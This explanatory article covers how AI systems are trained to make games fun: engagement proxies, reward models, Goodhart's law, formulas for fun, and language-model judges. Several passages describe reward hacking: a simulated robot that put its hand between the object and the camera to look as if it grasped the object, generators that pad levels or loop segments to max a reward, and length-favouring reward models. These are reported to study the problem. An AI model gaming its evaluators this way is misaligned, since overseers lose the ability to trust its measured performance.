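# Training AI to make things fun without training it to maximize engagement

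## What is being optimized when an AI is trained for fun?

Developers use AI systems to design game levels, write stories and tell jokes. Training a system to do this better requires a signal that separates good output from bad. For some tasks a program can supply the signal by checking whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests, but no program can check whether a joke is funny. Developers therefore train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, they may use players' ratings or the minutes people spend playing or reading, relying on these to rise and fall with enjoyment.

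This kind of automation has gone furthest in games. Candy Crush Saga has more than 18,700 levels, and its developer, the Swedish company King, uses AI to help create new ones and update old ones so that players do not feel bored, stuck or frustrated, according to AP's *How Candy Crush uses AI to keep players coming back* (2025). Bots play each level thousands of times before release to estimate its difficulty, King's director of AI Labs explained in mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga*. King's designers set the criteria for a level, a bot adjusts the level to meet them, and the designers choose among the results, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*. Other companies are automating more of the process. In October 2026, Playgama launched tools that let AI agents analyze, refine and update games on their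 own, according to Smith's *Playgama launches a suite of tools that lets AI agents analyze, refine* (2026). The less often designers step in, the more the finished game depends on how the system measures improvement.

Suppose an AI generates levels for a puzzle game. Each level is a grid of walls, ladders and treasure, and the player has to reach the treasure. The AI can make thousands of levels a day, and somebody has to tell it which ones are better.

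### Reward signals

One way to train an AI towards a goal is reinforcement learning. A program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, it learns from the points alone to heat a cold room and to stop once the room is warm enough.

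*PCGRL* (2020) brought the method to level design. The generator starts from a random grid, changes it step by step, and receives a reward for changes that bring the level closer to a goal. The goal has to be something a computer can calculate. *PCGRLLM* (2025) describes designing such rewards as a longstanding difficulty.

In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to build levels for Lode Runner, a 1983 puzzle game in which the player collects gold, avoids enemies and digs holes through bricks. The generator gained reward when a change made more gold reachable and lost reward when a change cut gold off. A simple search program checked which gold was reachable. To keep it fast, the researchers left out digging, enemies and the order in which the player picks up the gold. By this check, only 22.67%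 of the original, human-designed Lode Runner levels are playable. As Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge, a generator trained on it will learn to avoid layouts that require digging, even though digging is a large part of what makes the game a puzzle. A level also needs more than reachable gold to be fun. Levels from a generator that used reinforcement learning alone looked messy, so the researchers' own method also restricts the generator to small tile patterns copied from human-made levels.

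### Learning the reward from choices

If nobody can write a formula for a good level, a program can try to infer one from what players prefer. The usual approach is to show people two items and ask which is better. Comparisons are often easier and more reliable than scores, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A player who cannot decide between 6 and 7 out of 10 may easily say that this level was better than the last one.

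A reward model turns those choices into scores. It is a second AI model, trained to predict human judgements, and its score then serves as the reward for the generator. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a score *r* and sets the probability that a player prefers level A to level B at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

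Suppose three in four players prefer A to B, and three in four prefer B to C. Scores of 2.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C fit both results. The scores also predict that about 90% of players would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared the two. That figure comes from *e* to the power 2.2, which is roughly 9, and 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9.

To find such scores, the program computes a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the level the player picked. If it gave A a 75% chance over B, the penalty is 0.29 if the player chose A and 1.39 if the player chose B. The program repeatedly adjusts its parameters to lower the average penalty. Because the reward model takes a level's layout as input, it can also score levels that no one has played, which makes it useful for training a generator that produces thousands of them.

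*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training AI on simulated robot tasks and video games using people's choices between short clips. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. A backflip is hard to specify, but anyone can recognise one in a few seconds. Fun is also hard to specify, but it takes longer to judge. A person has to play a level to know whether it was enjoyable, and may not know until the next day whether the evening was well spent.

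The formula has two limits. First, only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the best of a hundred dull levels gets a high score even though it is dull. Second, a reward model learns to predict people's answers to the specific question they were asked. Bhaumik and colleagues surveyed 18 people, who looked at pictures of levels without playing them. The respondents did not judge levels from the reinforcement-learning generator more playable than levels from a pattern-copying method, although the researchers' own check found that 15% of the reinforcement-learning levels were playable and almost none of the others were. A reward model fitted to those answers would have learned to predict which levels look playable to people who have not tried them.

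### Fun, engagement and benefit

People who say a generator should make "better" levels may mean levels that provide more fun, engagement or benefit. Fun, or enjoyment, is how good an activity feels to the person doing it, as they would report it. Engagement is observable use, such as clicks, minutes, sessions and return visits. Benefit is what the person gains overall, taking into account what the activity displaced and how they judge it afterwards.

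The three often move together, because people tend to return to what they enjoy and drop what bores them. They can also come apart:

| Case | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| A player finishes a short puzzle game in one evening, loves it and never opens it again | Fun | Engagement |
| A player opens a game every morning to protect a 200-day streak and finds it a chore | Engagement | Fun |
| A player works through dreary practice puzzles and becomes much better at chess | Benefit | Fun |
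| A player has a wonderful time until 3 a.m. and fails an exam the next day | Fun | Benefit |

Heavy use alone does not show compulsion, which is continued use that a person does not endorse and finds hard to stop. A game's logs would look the same for two people who each play ninety minutes a day, even if one is glad to play that much and the other has tried three times to quit.

### What companies count

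Game and app companies use a few measures of engagement. Day-one retention is the share of new users who come back the day after they install. If 1,000 people install the puzzle game on Monday and 220 of them play on Tuesday, day-one retention is 22%. Day-seven and day-thirty retention work the same way. Session length is the average duration of one sitting. Churn is the share of users who stop coming back, and companies usually have to choose how long a user must be away before they count that user as gone.

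GameAnalytics' *2026 Mobile & PC Gaming Benchmarks* (2026) gives figures for 2025 from 16,262 mobile games, each with at least 1,000 monthly players.

| Measure | Median game | Top 1% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Day-one retention | about 22% | 64–68% |
| Day-seven retention | just under 4% | usually above 25% |
| Day-thirty retention | 0.68–0.79% | 13–15% |
| Session length | 3.1–3.5 minutes | usually above 22 minutes |
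| Playtime per player per day | about 12 minutes | usually above 94 minutes |

These numbers are attractive because every player generates them, including the great majority who never fill in a survey, and collecting them takes almost no effort once the game records its events. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, similarly rely on clicks and viewing time because people seldom rate what they watch. But training for clicks favours clickbait, as AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) points out.

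Engagement also earns studios money. Most mobile games are free to install and make their money from advertisements and small purchases, so a studio earns nothing from a player who has left, even though it may have paid for the advertisement that brought that player in. Mobile games made 55% of all games revenue in 2025, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025* (2026), and studios have been focusing more on retention.

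It is less clear what the numbers mean for players. GameAnalytics reads strong retention as a sign that players are finding "value, enjoyment, or a reason to return". Value is close to benefit and enjoyment is fun, but a reason to return could be a daily prize that expires at midnight. Designing for revenue can lead to different choices again. Unity's *What are analytics for games?*, a guide for developers from the maker of a widely used game engine, advises studios with low sales to look at difficulty, because players who find a game too easy will not buy boosters or hints. A studio that follows this advice may make its levels harder whether or not that makes them more fun.

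The measures also sometimes conflict with each other. In Game Industry Library's *Mobile Gaming Benchmarks 2025*, multiplayer games had the longest sessions, at 8 to 9 minutes, but retained players poorly over the long term, while board and card games retained them well. A level generator rewarded for long sessions might therefore build quite different games from one rewarded for day-thirty retention.

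### Liking and wanting

Psychology offers one explanation of how people can use something more without enjoying it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The central claim of this theory of drug addiction is that repeated use can strengthen wanting while liking stays level or declines.

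The evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes began with rats. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain regions involved in motivation. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own. But when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips. People with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

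*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a competing theory by Rolls, in which a single specification of what counts as a reward produces both the effort to get it and the pleasure of receiving it, so the dissociation between wanting and liking is only "apparent". This theory fits the ordinary case, in which people pursue what they enjoy, but it explains the rat findings less well. Neither side's evidence shows how often wanting and liking separate in people playing a puzzle game.

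The distinction between wanting and liking still helps in interpreting usage data. Return visits and session counts record what people seek out, which is closer to wanting, while fun as defined above is closer to liking. Robinson and Berridge also describe how someone with a compulsion can resist an urge many times, and can respond to incentives and threats, yet still give in eventually. Days off from a game are therefore weak evidence that a player is free to stop.

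### Goodhart's law

Optimizing for any proxy makes it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the result is over-optimization, which Lambert describes as the proxy continuing to rise while the quality it stood for improves and then gets worse.

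A proxy for fun can fail because it is noisy. Suppose six players rate each of a thousand generated levels and the developer keeps the top scorer. That level is probably good, but it probably also happened to get generous raters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the true goal and *ξ* an error. If the goal and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a level that measures 4 points above average is truly only 2 points above average, on average. Choosing by score still helps, even though the score overstates how good the chosen level is.

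Errors with occasional extreme values do more damage. When they are more extreme than anything the goal itself can produce, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true quality. Minutes played can easily contain such errors, since a player who falls asleep with the game open may log eight hours. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and also separates mild errors from extreme ones. It finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when errors are mild, and it constructs a case with extreme errors in which over-optimization occurs.

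The other failure occurs when the system raises the measure without making the result more fun. Rich, absorbing levels take longer to play, so playing time may track quality quite well across levels that people designed. A generator rewarded for playing time can reach the same total by adding long corridors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in chatbots: if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

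Using human judges does not prevent this. One of OpenAI's simulated robots was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. More evaluators watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let people judge depth. Similarly, more ratings would average out the luck in the thousand-level contest, but they would not stop a generator that is still rewarded by the minute from producing corridors.

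## What makes a game fun, and can it be written as a formula?

A level generator rewarded for each minute people play can pad its levels with corridors, because playing time is only a by-product of fun. A developer could instead try to work out what makes a level enjoyable, express it as a formula a computer can calculate, and reward the generator using that formula. This requires a theory of fun precise enough to make predictions, and most attempts so far have started from the idea that games are fun because people learn from them.

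### Fun as learning

In *A Theory of Fun for Game Design*, the game designer Raph Koster argued that a game is fun when players learn new skills from it, according to the summary in *The Fun Facets of Mario* (Wang, Liu and Yannakakis, 2022). A level contains patterns, such as a gap followed by a moving enemy, and it isn't fun if players have already mastered them or find them too hard. For example, noughts and crosses can delight a small child but bore an adult who knows how to force a draw.

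The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word flow for complete absorption in an activity, and associated it with challenges that match a person's skill. Flow theory and Koster's theory both favour levels of medium difficulty, but they make different predictions about a player who has stopped improving. If the challenge still matches the player's skill, flow theory predicts enjoyment, while Koster's theory predicts boredom because the player has nothing left to learn.

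A third version comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who defined fun as the improvement in a learner's model of the world. Researchers call this learning progress. In its simplest form it is the drop in a learner's prediction error *e* from one moment to the next:

$$\text{learning progress}_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$$

Suppose a player is guessing where a jumping enemy will land. If the typical error falls from five tiles to two, learning progress is 3. If the player already guesses perfectly, the error stays at zero, and if the enemy lands at random, the error may stay at five tiles. Learning progress is zero in both cases. Enjoyment should therefore be highest at intermediate difficulty and lower at both ends, a pattern called an inverted U.

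### Testing the prediction on players' votes

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) looked for this pattern in three games whose players build levels for one another. Robozzle is a puzzle game in which players write short programs to steer a spaceship. Trackmania is a racing game, and Super Mario Maker is a platform game in which players run and jump past obstacles to reach a goal. The combined data included about 262,000 levels and 1.8 million votes.

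| | Robozzle | Trackmania | Super Mario Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 7,994 | 138,662 | 115,032 |
| Votes | 376,341 | 614,770 | 795,313 |
| Measure of difficulty | Players' average rating, from 1 to 5 | One of four categories, chosen by the track's creator | Share of players who tried the level and failed to finish |
| Measure of enjoyment | Upvotes as a share of all votes | Number of awards from players | Share of players who gave the level a star |
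| Linear effect of difficulty | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| Squared effect of difficulty | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.002 |

The last two rows come from fitting the curve *a* + *b* × difficulty + *c* × difficulty² to the enjoyment scores. A negative *c* means the curve bends downwards, like an inverted U. All three values of *c* were negative and statistically significant, so players tended to prefer levels of intermediate difficulty. The sizes of these values can't be compared between games because each game measured enjoyment in different units. Statistical significance is also little evidence of importance here, because with 115,032 levels even a tiny effect can be significant. The effect in Super Mario Maker was −0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

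The data from two of the games have weaknesses. Robozzle players rated both difficulty and quality, and Brändle and colleagues point out that players may call a level "intermediate" because they enjoyed it. In Trackmania, enjoyment was measured by total awards, so tracks that attracted more drivers had more chances to collect them. Super Mario Maker has the best measures, because difficulty was based on players' performance and enjoyment was measured as a share of the people who tried the level. But its data fit the theory least well, since very easy levels did better than slightly harder ones and an S-shaped curve described the data better than an inverted U.

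One possible reason is that players care whether a level is as hard as they expected. Creators had put each Super Mario Maker level into a difficulty category, and the researchers compared the category with the share of players who failed. Levels earned the most stars when the two agreed. The coefficient on the squared mismatch was −0.06, which is 40 times its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty). The effect of difficulty itself was only about 9 times its standard error, so the statistical evidence for it was much weaker. This conflicts with an earlier theory that people have most fun when they learn faster than they expected, which would favour levels that are easier than their labels.

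The other possible reason is that people enjoy succeeding. Brändle and colleagues could not tell from the votes whether people enjoyed success or liked easy levels, so they ran two experiments.

### What people do when nothing is at stake

In the first experiment, 98 people spent ten minutes guessing the numbers that a series of machines would produce. They received $3 however they played. After three guesses on a machine, they could leave it at any time. Each machine had its own average and one of five levels of variance, from 0.1 (almost the same number every time) to 1,000 (close to random).

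The researchers also simulated a learner that tracks each machine's average and leaves once its estimate moves by less than 0.5. The simulation shows why machines with intermediate variance should hold attention longest. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10, expressed as a variance, and the machine produces 70. The estimate moves towards 70 by the fraction 10/(10 + *v*), where *v* is the machine's variance. At a variance of 0.1, the estimate moves by 19.8, and a second 70 moves it by only another 0.1 because there is almost nothing left to learn. At a variance of 1,000, the estimate moves by about 0.2 each time because a single number carries little information. At a variance of 10, the estimate moves by 10, then by 3.3, and keeps improving for several more turns.

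People did show an inverted U, but they made the most guesses at machines with a variance of 1, which are more predictable than the machines the simulated learner kept learning from for longest. Brändle and colleagues found that the simulated peak shifts towards predictable machines if the learner starts out expecting them. The theory can therefore fit the result by assuming that people did too, but nobody measured their expectations at the start.

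The second experiment gave 44 people large grids of hidden numbers to uncover, one tile at a time. Smooth grids were easier to predict because neighbouring tiles had similar numbers. People again stayed longest with grids that were easier than the simulation would suggest, and the curve turned downward only for the very smoothest grids. They also uncovered more tiles in grids with higher numbers, by roughly 8% for each standard deviation, even though the numbers did not add up to a score, earn money or serve any other purpose. A designer could apparently keep people playing slightly longer just by showing them bigger numbers.

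Both experiments measured how long people continued, which Brändle and colleagues class as closer to wanting than to liking. The votes are closer to liking, since players gave them after trying a level. The two kinds of data show similar patterns, which is some reassurance that they reflect the same thing, but no one in the experiments reported how much fun they were having.

An experiment by Cutting and colleagues (2023), which Brändle and colleagues discuss, bears on whether flow or learning makes games fun. The game adjusted its difficulty in a way designed to limit players' learning progress, and the researchers found no relationship between enjoyment and the balance of difficulty and skill. If that result holds up, matching the difficulty to the player is not enough, and medium difficulty is enjoyable mainly when it lets people improve. Learning is not enough either, because people can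 learn while revising for an exam and still be bored. It is also not always necessary, because some people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube for the hundredth time.

A reward for intermediate difficulty would therefore capture only part of what players enjoy. Game studios also have other reasons to adjust difficulty, including retention. A more ambitious approach is to combine several properties of a game and see how well they predict fun together.

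### Predicting fun from simulated play

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 121 two-player board games in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. Most were variations on noughts and crosses, such as requiring four in a row on a 10 × 10 board or letting the second player place two pieces on their first turn. They asked 246 people to read the rules, think about each game for at least a minute, and rate how fun it was from 0 to 100. Nobody played a game against an opponent before rating it.

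To predict the ratings, the researchers wrote a program that plays like a beginner. It looks one move ahead and scores each possible move, adding points for extending its own line, for blocking the opponent and for staying near the centre. The points for a line double with each piece, so two in a row is worth 4 and three in a row is worth 8. The program then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. A move worth 4 points more than another is about 55 (*e*⁴) times as likely to be chosen.

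The researchers simulated 120 games for each measurement and calculated three properties:

- **Balance** is how close the results come to half wins, half losses and no draws.
- **Reward for thinking** is how often the program beats an opponent that moves at random. If random moves do just as well, thinking is pointless.
- **Length** is the average number of moves, with the formula allowing for games that are too short or too long.

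A weighted combination of the three explained 57% of the variation in the games' average fun ratings (R² = 0.57). To estimate how much a formula could be expected to explain, the researchers split the human raters at random into two halves and found that one half's averages explained 60% of the variation in the other's. The formula therefore did almost as well as another group of people would have. It also held up when the researchers fitted it on half of the games and tested it on the rest. Simpler features, such as board size, did worse. Many 10 × 10 games got below-average ratings, and the favourite was a 5 × 5 game in which the player who gets three in a row loses.

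Making the simulated player stronger made the predictions worse. A program that searched about five moves ahead was a poorer model of how a newcomer would experience the games. This matters for studios that use bots to test levels, because a bot that plays too well may make a good contest look trivial or fail to reveal the moves that ordinary players would struggle with.

The 60% ceiling reflects how much people disagreed about fun. They disagreed less about whether a game was fair, and there the same kind of simulation explained 81% of the variation out of a possible 82%. When the formula predicts an average rating, differences of taste count as noise. A game that half of players love and half hate can get the same average as one that everybody finds tolerable, so training a generator on the average would not favor the first.

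The ratings also measure only how fun people expect a game to be after reading its rules. Those people can overlook a tedious endgame, much as the people who judged pictures of Lode Runner levels could not tell which ones were playable. There is some evidence that these expectations matter once play begins. In a separate experiment, 302 people played a selection of the games against each other, and opponents sometimes offered a draw. Players were somewhat more willing to decline a draw and keep playing, even from a slightly worse position, if raters had judged the game to be fun. Collins and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only 142 offers.

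These formulas were built to explain people's judgements. Using one as a reward is a harder test, because a generator will search for whatever scores well, including levels unlike any that people have rated.

### Designing a level one tile at a time

The generator in *PCGRL* edits a grid step by step and earns rewards for moving it closer to a goal. This task is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state (the grid) and the chosen action (changing one tile or leaving it alone).

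The researchers tried three ways of giving the generator control. In the "narrow" version, the computer picks a tile and the generator chooses what to put there. In the "turtle" version, the generator moves around the grid and edits tiles as it goes. In the "wide" version, it can change any tile at any time. All three could learn to make acceptable mazes, though the mazes differed in style.

The goals were written by hand, and none included fun. A maze had to be fully connected, and its longest route had to grow by at least 20 tiles. A dungeon based on The Legend of Zelda needed one player, one key and one door, no enemies within three tiles of the start, and a route of at least 16 steps. A level for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates onto targets, had to take at least 18 steps to solve.

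The results were worst for Sokoban. Between 67.5% and 88.3% of the generated levels were solvable, depending on the version, but most took fewer than 18 steps. The researchers attributed this to the program that checked solutions, which stopped after examining about 5,000 positions to limit training time. The checker could not distinguish a good puzzle that needed a longer search from an impossible one, so the generator could not earn a reward for levels too hard for the checker to solve.

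The reward also did nothing to encourage variety. If the goal is the longest possible route through a 10 × 10 maze, which is 54 tiles, a well-trained generator will produce only mazes with a route that long. And if it may change every tile, it can build the same optimal level from any starting grid. The researchers therefore let it change only 20% of the tiles during training, so that different random starts would lead to different levels.

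### Rewarding moderate variety

In *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Liu and Yannakakis (2021) included variety in the reward for a generator that builds an endless Super Mario Bros level one segment at a time. (PCG stands for procedural content generation, the automatic creation of game content.) The reward is meant to describe the player's experience. Drawing on Koster's theory, they reasoned that a segment too much like the last few offers nothing new to learn, while a completely different one gives players no chance to use what they have just learned. The reward therefore favours moderate change, or divergence, between segments.

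In *The Fun Facets of Mario*, Wang and colleagues developed the method further and measured two kinds of divergence. Level divergence compares how segments look by counting how often each pattern of 2 × 2 tiles occurs in them. If two segments contain the same patterns in the same proportions, their divergence is 0, and it rises as the proportions grow further apart. Gameplay divergence compares how segments play. A simulated player runs through both, and the program measures the distance between the two paths after stretching them in time so that a slower run is not penalised.

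The reward compares each new segment with the four before it. Let *D* be the divergence from one of those earlier segments and *g* the target, which the researchers set at 0.1 for level divergence. The comparison earns

$$\min\left\{ r,\; 1 - \frac{|D - g|}{g} \right\}$$

The second term equals 1 when the divergence is on target and falls as the divergence moves away in either direction. The cap, *r*, is 0.8 for the previous segment, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three before it. The caps shrink on the assumption that players' memories fade, so older segments count for less and have a wider acceptable range. The program adds the four results and divides by 2, the sum of the caps, so the highest possible score is 1.

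Here is one step, using made-up divergences:

| Compared with | Divergence | Closeness to target | Cap | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous segment | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two segments back | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Three segments back | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Four segments back | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The points add up to 1.9, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.95. The segment two back loses a little because its divergence of 0.15 is just above its acceptable range of 0.06 to 0.14. The segment four back is equally far from the target but loses nothing because its range is 0.02 to 0.18.

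The formula penalizes too much change more than too little. A segment identical to all four of its predecessors scores 0, while one with a divergence of 0.3 from each scores −2. This asymmetry comes from the choice to measure distance as a fraction of a small target. Nothing in Koster's theory implies that novelty is worse than repetition.

Wang and colleagues also chose that target without using players' opinions. They picked values that separated good from bad among 1,000 randomly generated levels, then checked that the formula gave high scores to most of 729 stretches from the original, human-designed games. That check assumes professionally designed levels are fun for everyone, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

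### Did players agree?

A few years later, *Fun as Moderate Divergence* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula with more than 90 participants. Moderate divergence in both the levels and the gameplay was "highly consistent" with what participants perceived as fun. This is the best evidence so far that a hand-written formula of this kind measures something players notice.

The generators did less well. Researchers had trained them for different types of player, but they only partly matched the preferred experience, and only for some players. A good measure did not guarantee a generator that satisfied individuals. The earlier experiments suggest one reason. Besides a "runner" that hurries to the end, Wang and colleagues had simulated a "killer" that goes after enemies and a "collector" that goes after coins. The generator trained with the killer produced fewer enemies, and the one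 trained with the collector produced fewer coins. Each enemy or coin drew the simulated player off course, which made its paths more varied than the formula's target, so a person who loves fighting enemies would get fewer of them in a level meant to suit that person.

### Rewards from modelled emotion

Another way to personalise a reward is to model what players feel. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) generated rally-game tracks intended to produce a chosen pattern of arousal (how intense or exciting an experience is). They used recordings from more than 100 people who had driven one track and reported their arousal from moment to moment.

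To predict arousal on a new track, a simulated car drives it. Every three seconds, the program takes 29 measurements, such as speed and distance to opponents, and finds the most similar moments in the human recordings. If arousal mostly rose at those moments, it predicts a rise. The reward is

$$R = -D(A_{\text{level}}, A_{\text{target}})$$

where *D* is the area between the predicted arousal curve and the curve the designer asked for. A perfect match earns 0 and anything else is negative. A designer can ask for arousal that rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises, falls and rises again, which makes this more flexible than a single score for excitement.

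The researchers divided the drivers into beginners, "excited experts" and "unexcited experts". For unexcited experts, the generated tracks matched a target of constantly rising arousal 97.4% of the time, but random tracks matched it 89.8% of the time. These high scores are odd, because in the original recordings this group's arousal rose sharply at the start and then gradually fell. One possible explanation is that the program ignored small changes, which would remove much of the slow decline from the data and keep the sharp rise. When the target was falling arousal, the match for this group was only 53.4%.

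No human drove the generated tracks, so these figures measure agreement with the model, not what people felt. The human data came from a single track. The simulated car accelerates constantly and crashes into opponents that most people would avoid. High arousal may also come from frustration or fear of losing. A developer who wanted to turn this method into a reward for fun would still have to decide which pattern of arousal is enjoyable and for which players.

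### Letting a language model write the reward

A designer could describe a level in words and let a language model write the reward code. *PCGRLLM* tested this with short stories, such as one in which the player must encounter a bat, pick up a key and escape through a door. The language model writes a reward program, a generator trains on it, and the language model examines the resulting levels and revises the program. *PCGRLLM* repeated this for six rounds.

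On average, the best version scored 0.42 out of 1 for how well the levels fitted the stories, the same as rewards written and revised by people, but there were large differences on individual stories. In the story with the bat, the human-written reward scored 1.00 and the language model's scored 0.07. In another, where a key opens a door to a treasure, the human-written reward scored 0.01 and the language model's scored 0.87. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well write better reward code.

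The method still needs a way to tell which reward program is best. Revision improved the results when a fixed checking program scored the levels, from 0.05 to 0.14 in one comparison. It made them worse when the language model scored the levels itself, from 0.13 to 0.07, because the model's mistaken scores misdirected the search. Even an accurate check measured only whether the level fitted the story, so a bat counted as encountered if it was within two tiles of the player's route, whether or not meeting it was exciting. Automating the code saves a designer work, but someone still has to decide what the code should measure.

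### High scores for dull levels

Each of these rewards leaves out most of a game. Wang and colleagues list six elements that shape a player's experience (visuals, story, rules, sound, levels and gameplay), but their formula covers only two. It doesn't account for jokes, surprises set up ten minutes earlier, or whether the player has already seen something similar in another game. Human designers consider such things without writing them down, but a generator isn't trained to, because only what is in the formula affects its reward.

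Even the qualities a formula includes can turn out badly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only variety in gameplay, the simulated player's paths varied as intended, but the levels repeated similar patterns and had what the researchers call a "monotonous feel". Adding level divergence to the reward fixed that problem, but further work in 2023 showed that levels from this family of generators can still be quite similar to one another.

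The formula also has a loophole. If five segments each have a divergence of exactly 0.1 from the other four, the generator can repeat them in the same order forever and earn the full score of 1 for every new segment. Each new segment is exactly on target compared with the previous four, and the comparison doesn't include the identical segment five back. The generator has access to the last four segments when it chooses the next one, which is enough to continue the loop. Comparing each segment with the previous ten would only lengthen the shortest perfect loop to eleven segments.

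## Can AI judges stand in for human players?

Anyone playing a Mario level that repeats the same five segments would soon notice, even though the formula gives every new segment the maximum score. Studios test games on people partly to catch problems like this. But playtests take time to organise, studios have to repeat them after each change, and a generator may produce thousands of levels a day. Developers and researchers have therefore begun using language models as "AI judges" to predict how much people would enjoy a game. An AI judge answers in seconds, and because it was trained on a great deal of writing about games, it may detect things that no one has thought to put into a formula.

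### Rating games from their rules

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the 121 variations on noughts and crosses from the earlier study of predicted fun. More than 450 people had judged these games, some rating how fun each game was and others predicting who would win, with about 20 people per game for each question. The models received almost the same instructions and answered 20 times per game, so that each average came from a similar number of ratings. Raters scored how fun each game was compared with others of its kind, and could define fun as they wished.

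The researchers scored each model by how much of the variation in people's average ratings its own averages explained (R²). As in the earlier study, the realistic ceiling for fun is 0.60. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, generally matched people's fun ratings better than models without that training, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.1. But most of the language models in Collins and colleagues' original study did worse than the formula based on simulated beginners. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was a partial exception. The formula had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to human ratings but gave the language models no examples.

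More advanced reasoning models did not consistently match people's judgments more closely. The predictions of who would win suggest one reason. Each prediction was a number from −1 (the first player is certain to lose) to 1 (the first player is certain to win). For 78 games, the researchers could also estimate the result under perfect play. OpenAI's models came steadily closer to these estimates, with R² rising from 0.38 for GPT-4 to 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people. But the models' agreement with people rose only up to o3, then fell with GPT-5. For a game on a 3 × 3 board where the first player starts by placing two pieces, GPT-5 predicted 1.00, while people averaged 0.54. GPT-5 is right about perfect play but, like a test bot that plays too well, it may underrate a game that two beginners would find close.

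Judging fun is also difficult because a model has to decide which qualities matter and how much. The models gave very different scores even though their written reasoning mentioned much the same qualities: strategic richness almost every time, challenge at least 95% of the time, and balance between 48% and 86% of the time, depending on the model.

The models also usually assessed a game without imagining how it would play out. In the three reasoning models whose reasoning the researchers could read, at least 94% of the fun assessments compared the game with a familiar one, but only 11% to 41% included an imagined sequence of moves. Such comparisons can mislead. When DeepSeek R1 assessed a game of four in a row on a 4 × 9 board, its reasoning raised concerns about players stacking pieces in columns, as they do in Connect 4. But in these games, as in noughts and crosses, a piece can go on any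 empty square. DeepSeek R1 gave the game 38 out of 100, a lower score than people gave it, and cited "simulations" in which the first player won about 75% of the time, although nothing in its reasoning produced that figure.

GPT-5 was the newest model in the comparison, and later models may do better. But people rated these games before playing them, so even a perfect match with their ratings would show only that an AI judge could predict how appealing a set of rules looks to a newcomer.

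### MeepleLM: learning from players' reviews

Players' reviews are better evidence of whether a game was enjoyable. *MeepleLM* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses them to train a "virtual playtester" that reads a board game's rulebook, then reviews and rates the game from the point of view of a particular type of player.

The researchers collected 1,727 rulebooks and 1.8 million ratings with comments from online communities. A language model removed comments that were too short, off-topic or inconsistent with their rating. It also scored how well each comment connected a rule to what happened in play and how that felt. The researchers kept about 150,000 high-scoring comments, or 8%, while roughly preserving the original spread of ratings. This selected informative examples but favoured players who explain their reactions well over those who only say they enjoyed the game.

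Next, they grouped similar reviews by computer, and a language model and human experts turned the groups into five player types, or personas:

| Persona | What this player cares about |
|---|---|
| System Purist | Strategy, balance and well-designed rules |
| Efficiency Essentialist | Enjoyment that repays the time and effort |
| Narrative Architect | Story and immersion |
| Social Lubricator | Conversation and a party atmosphere |
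| Thrill Seeker | High risks and high rewards |

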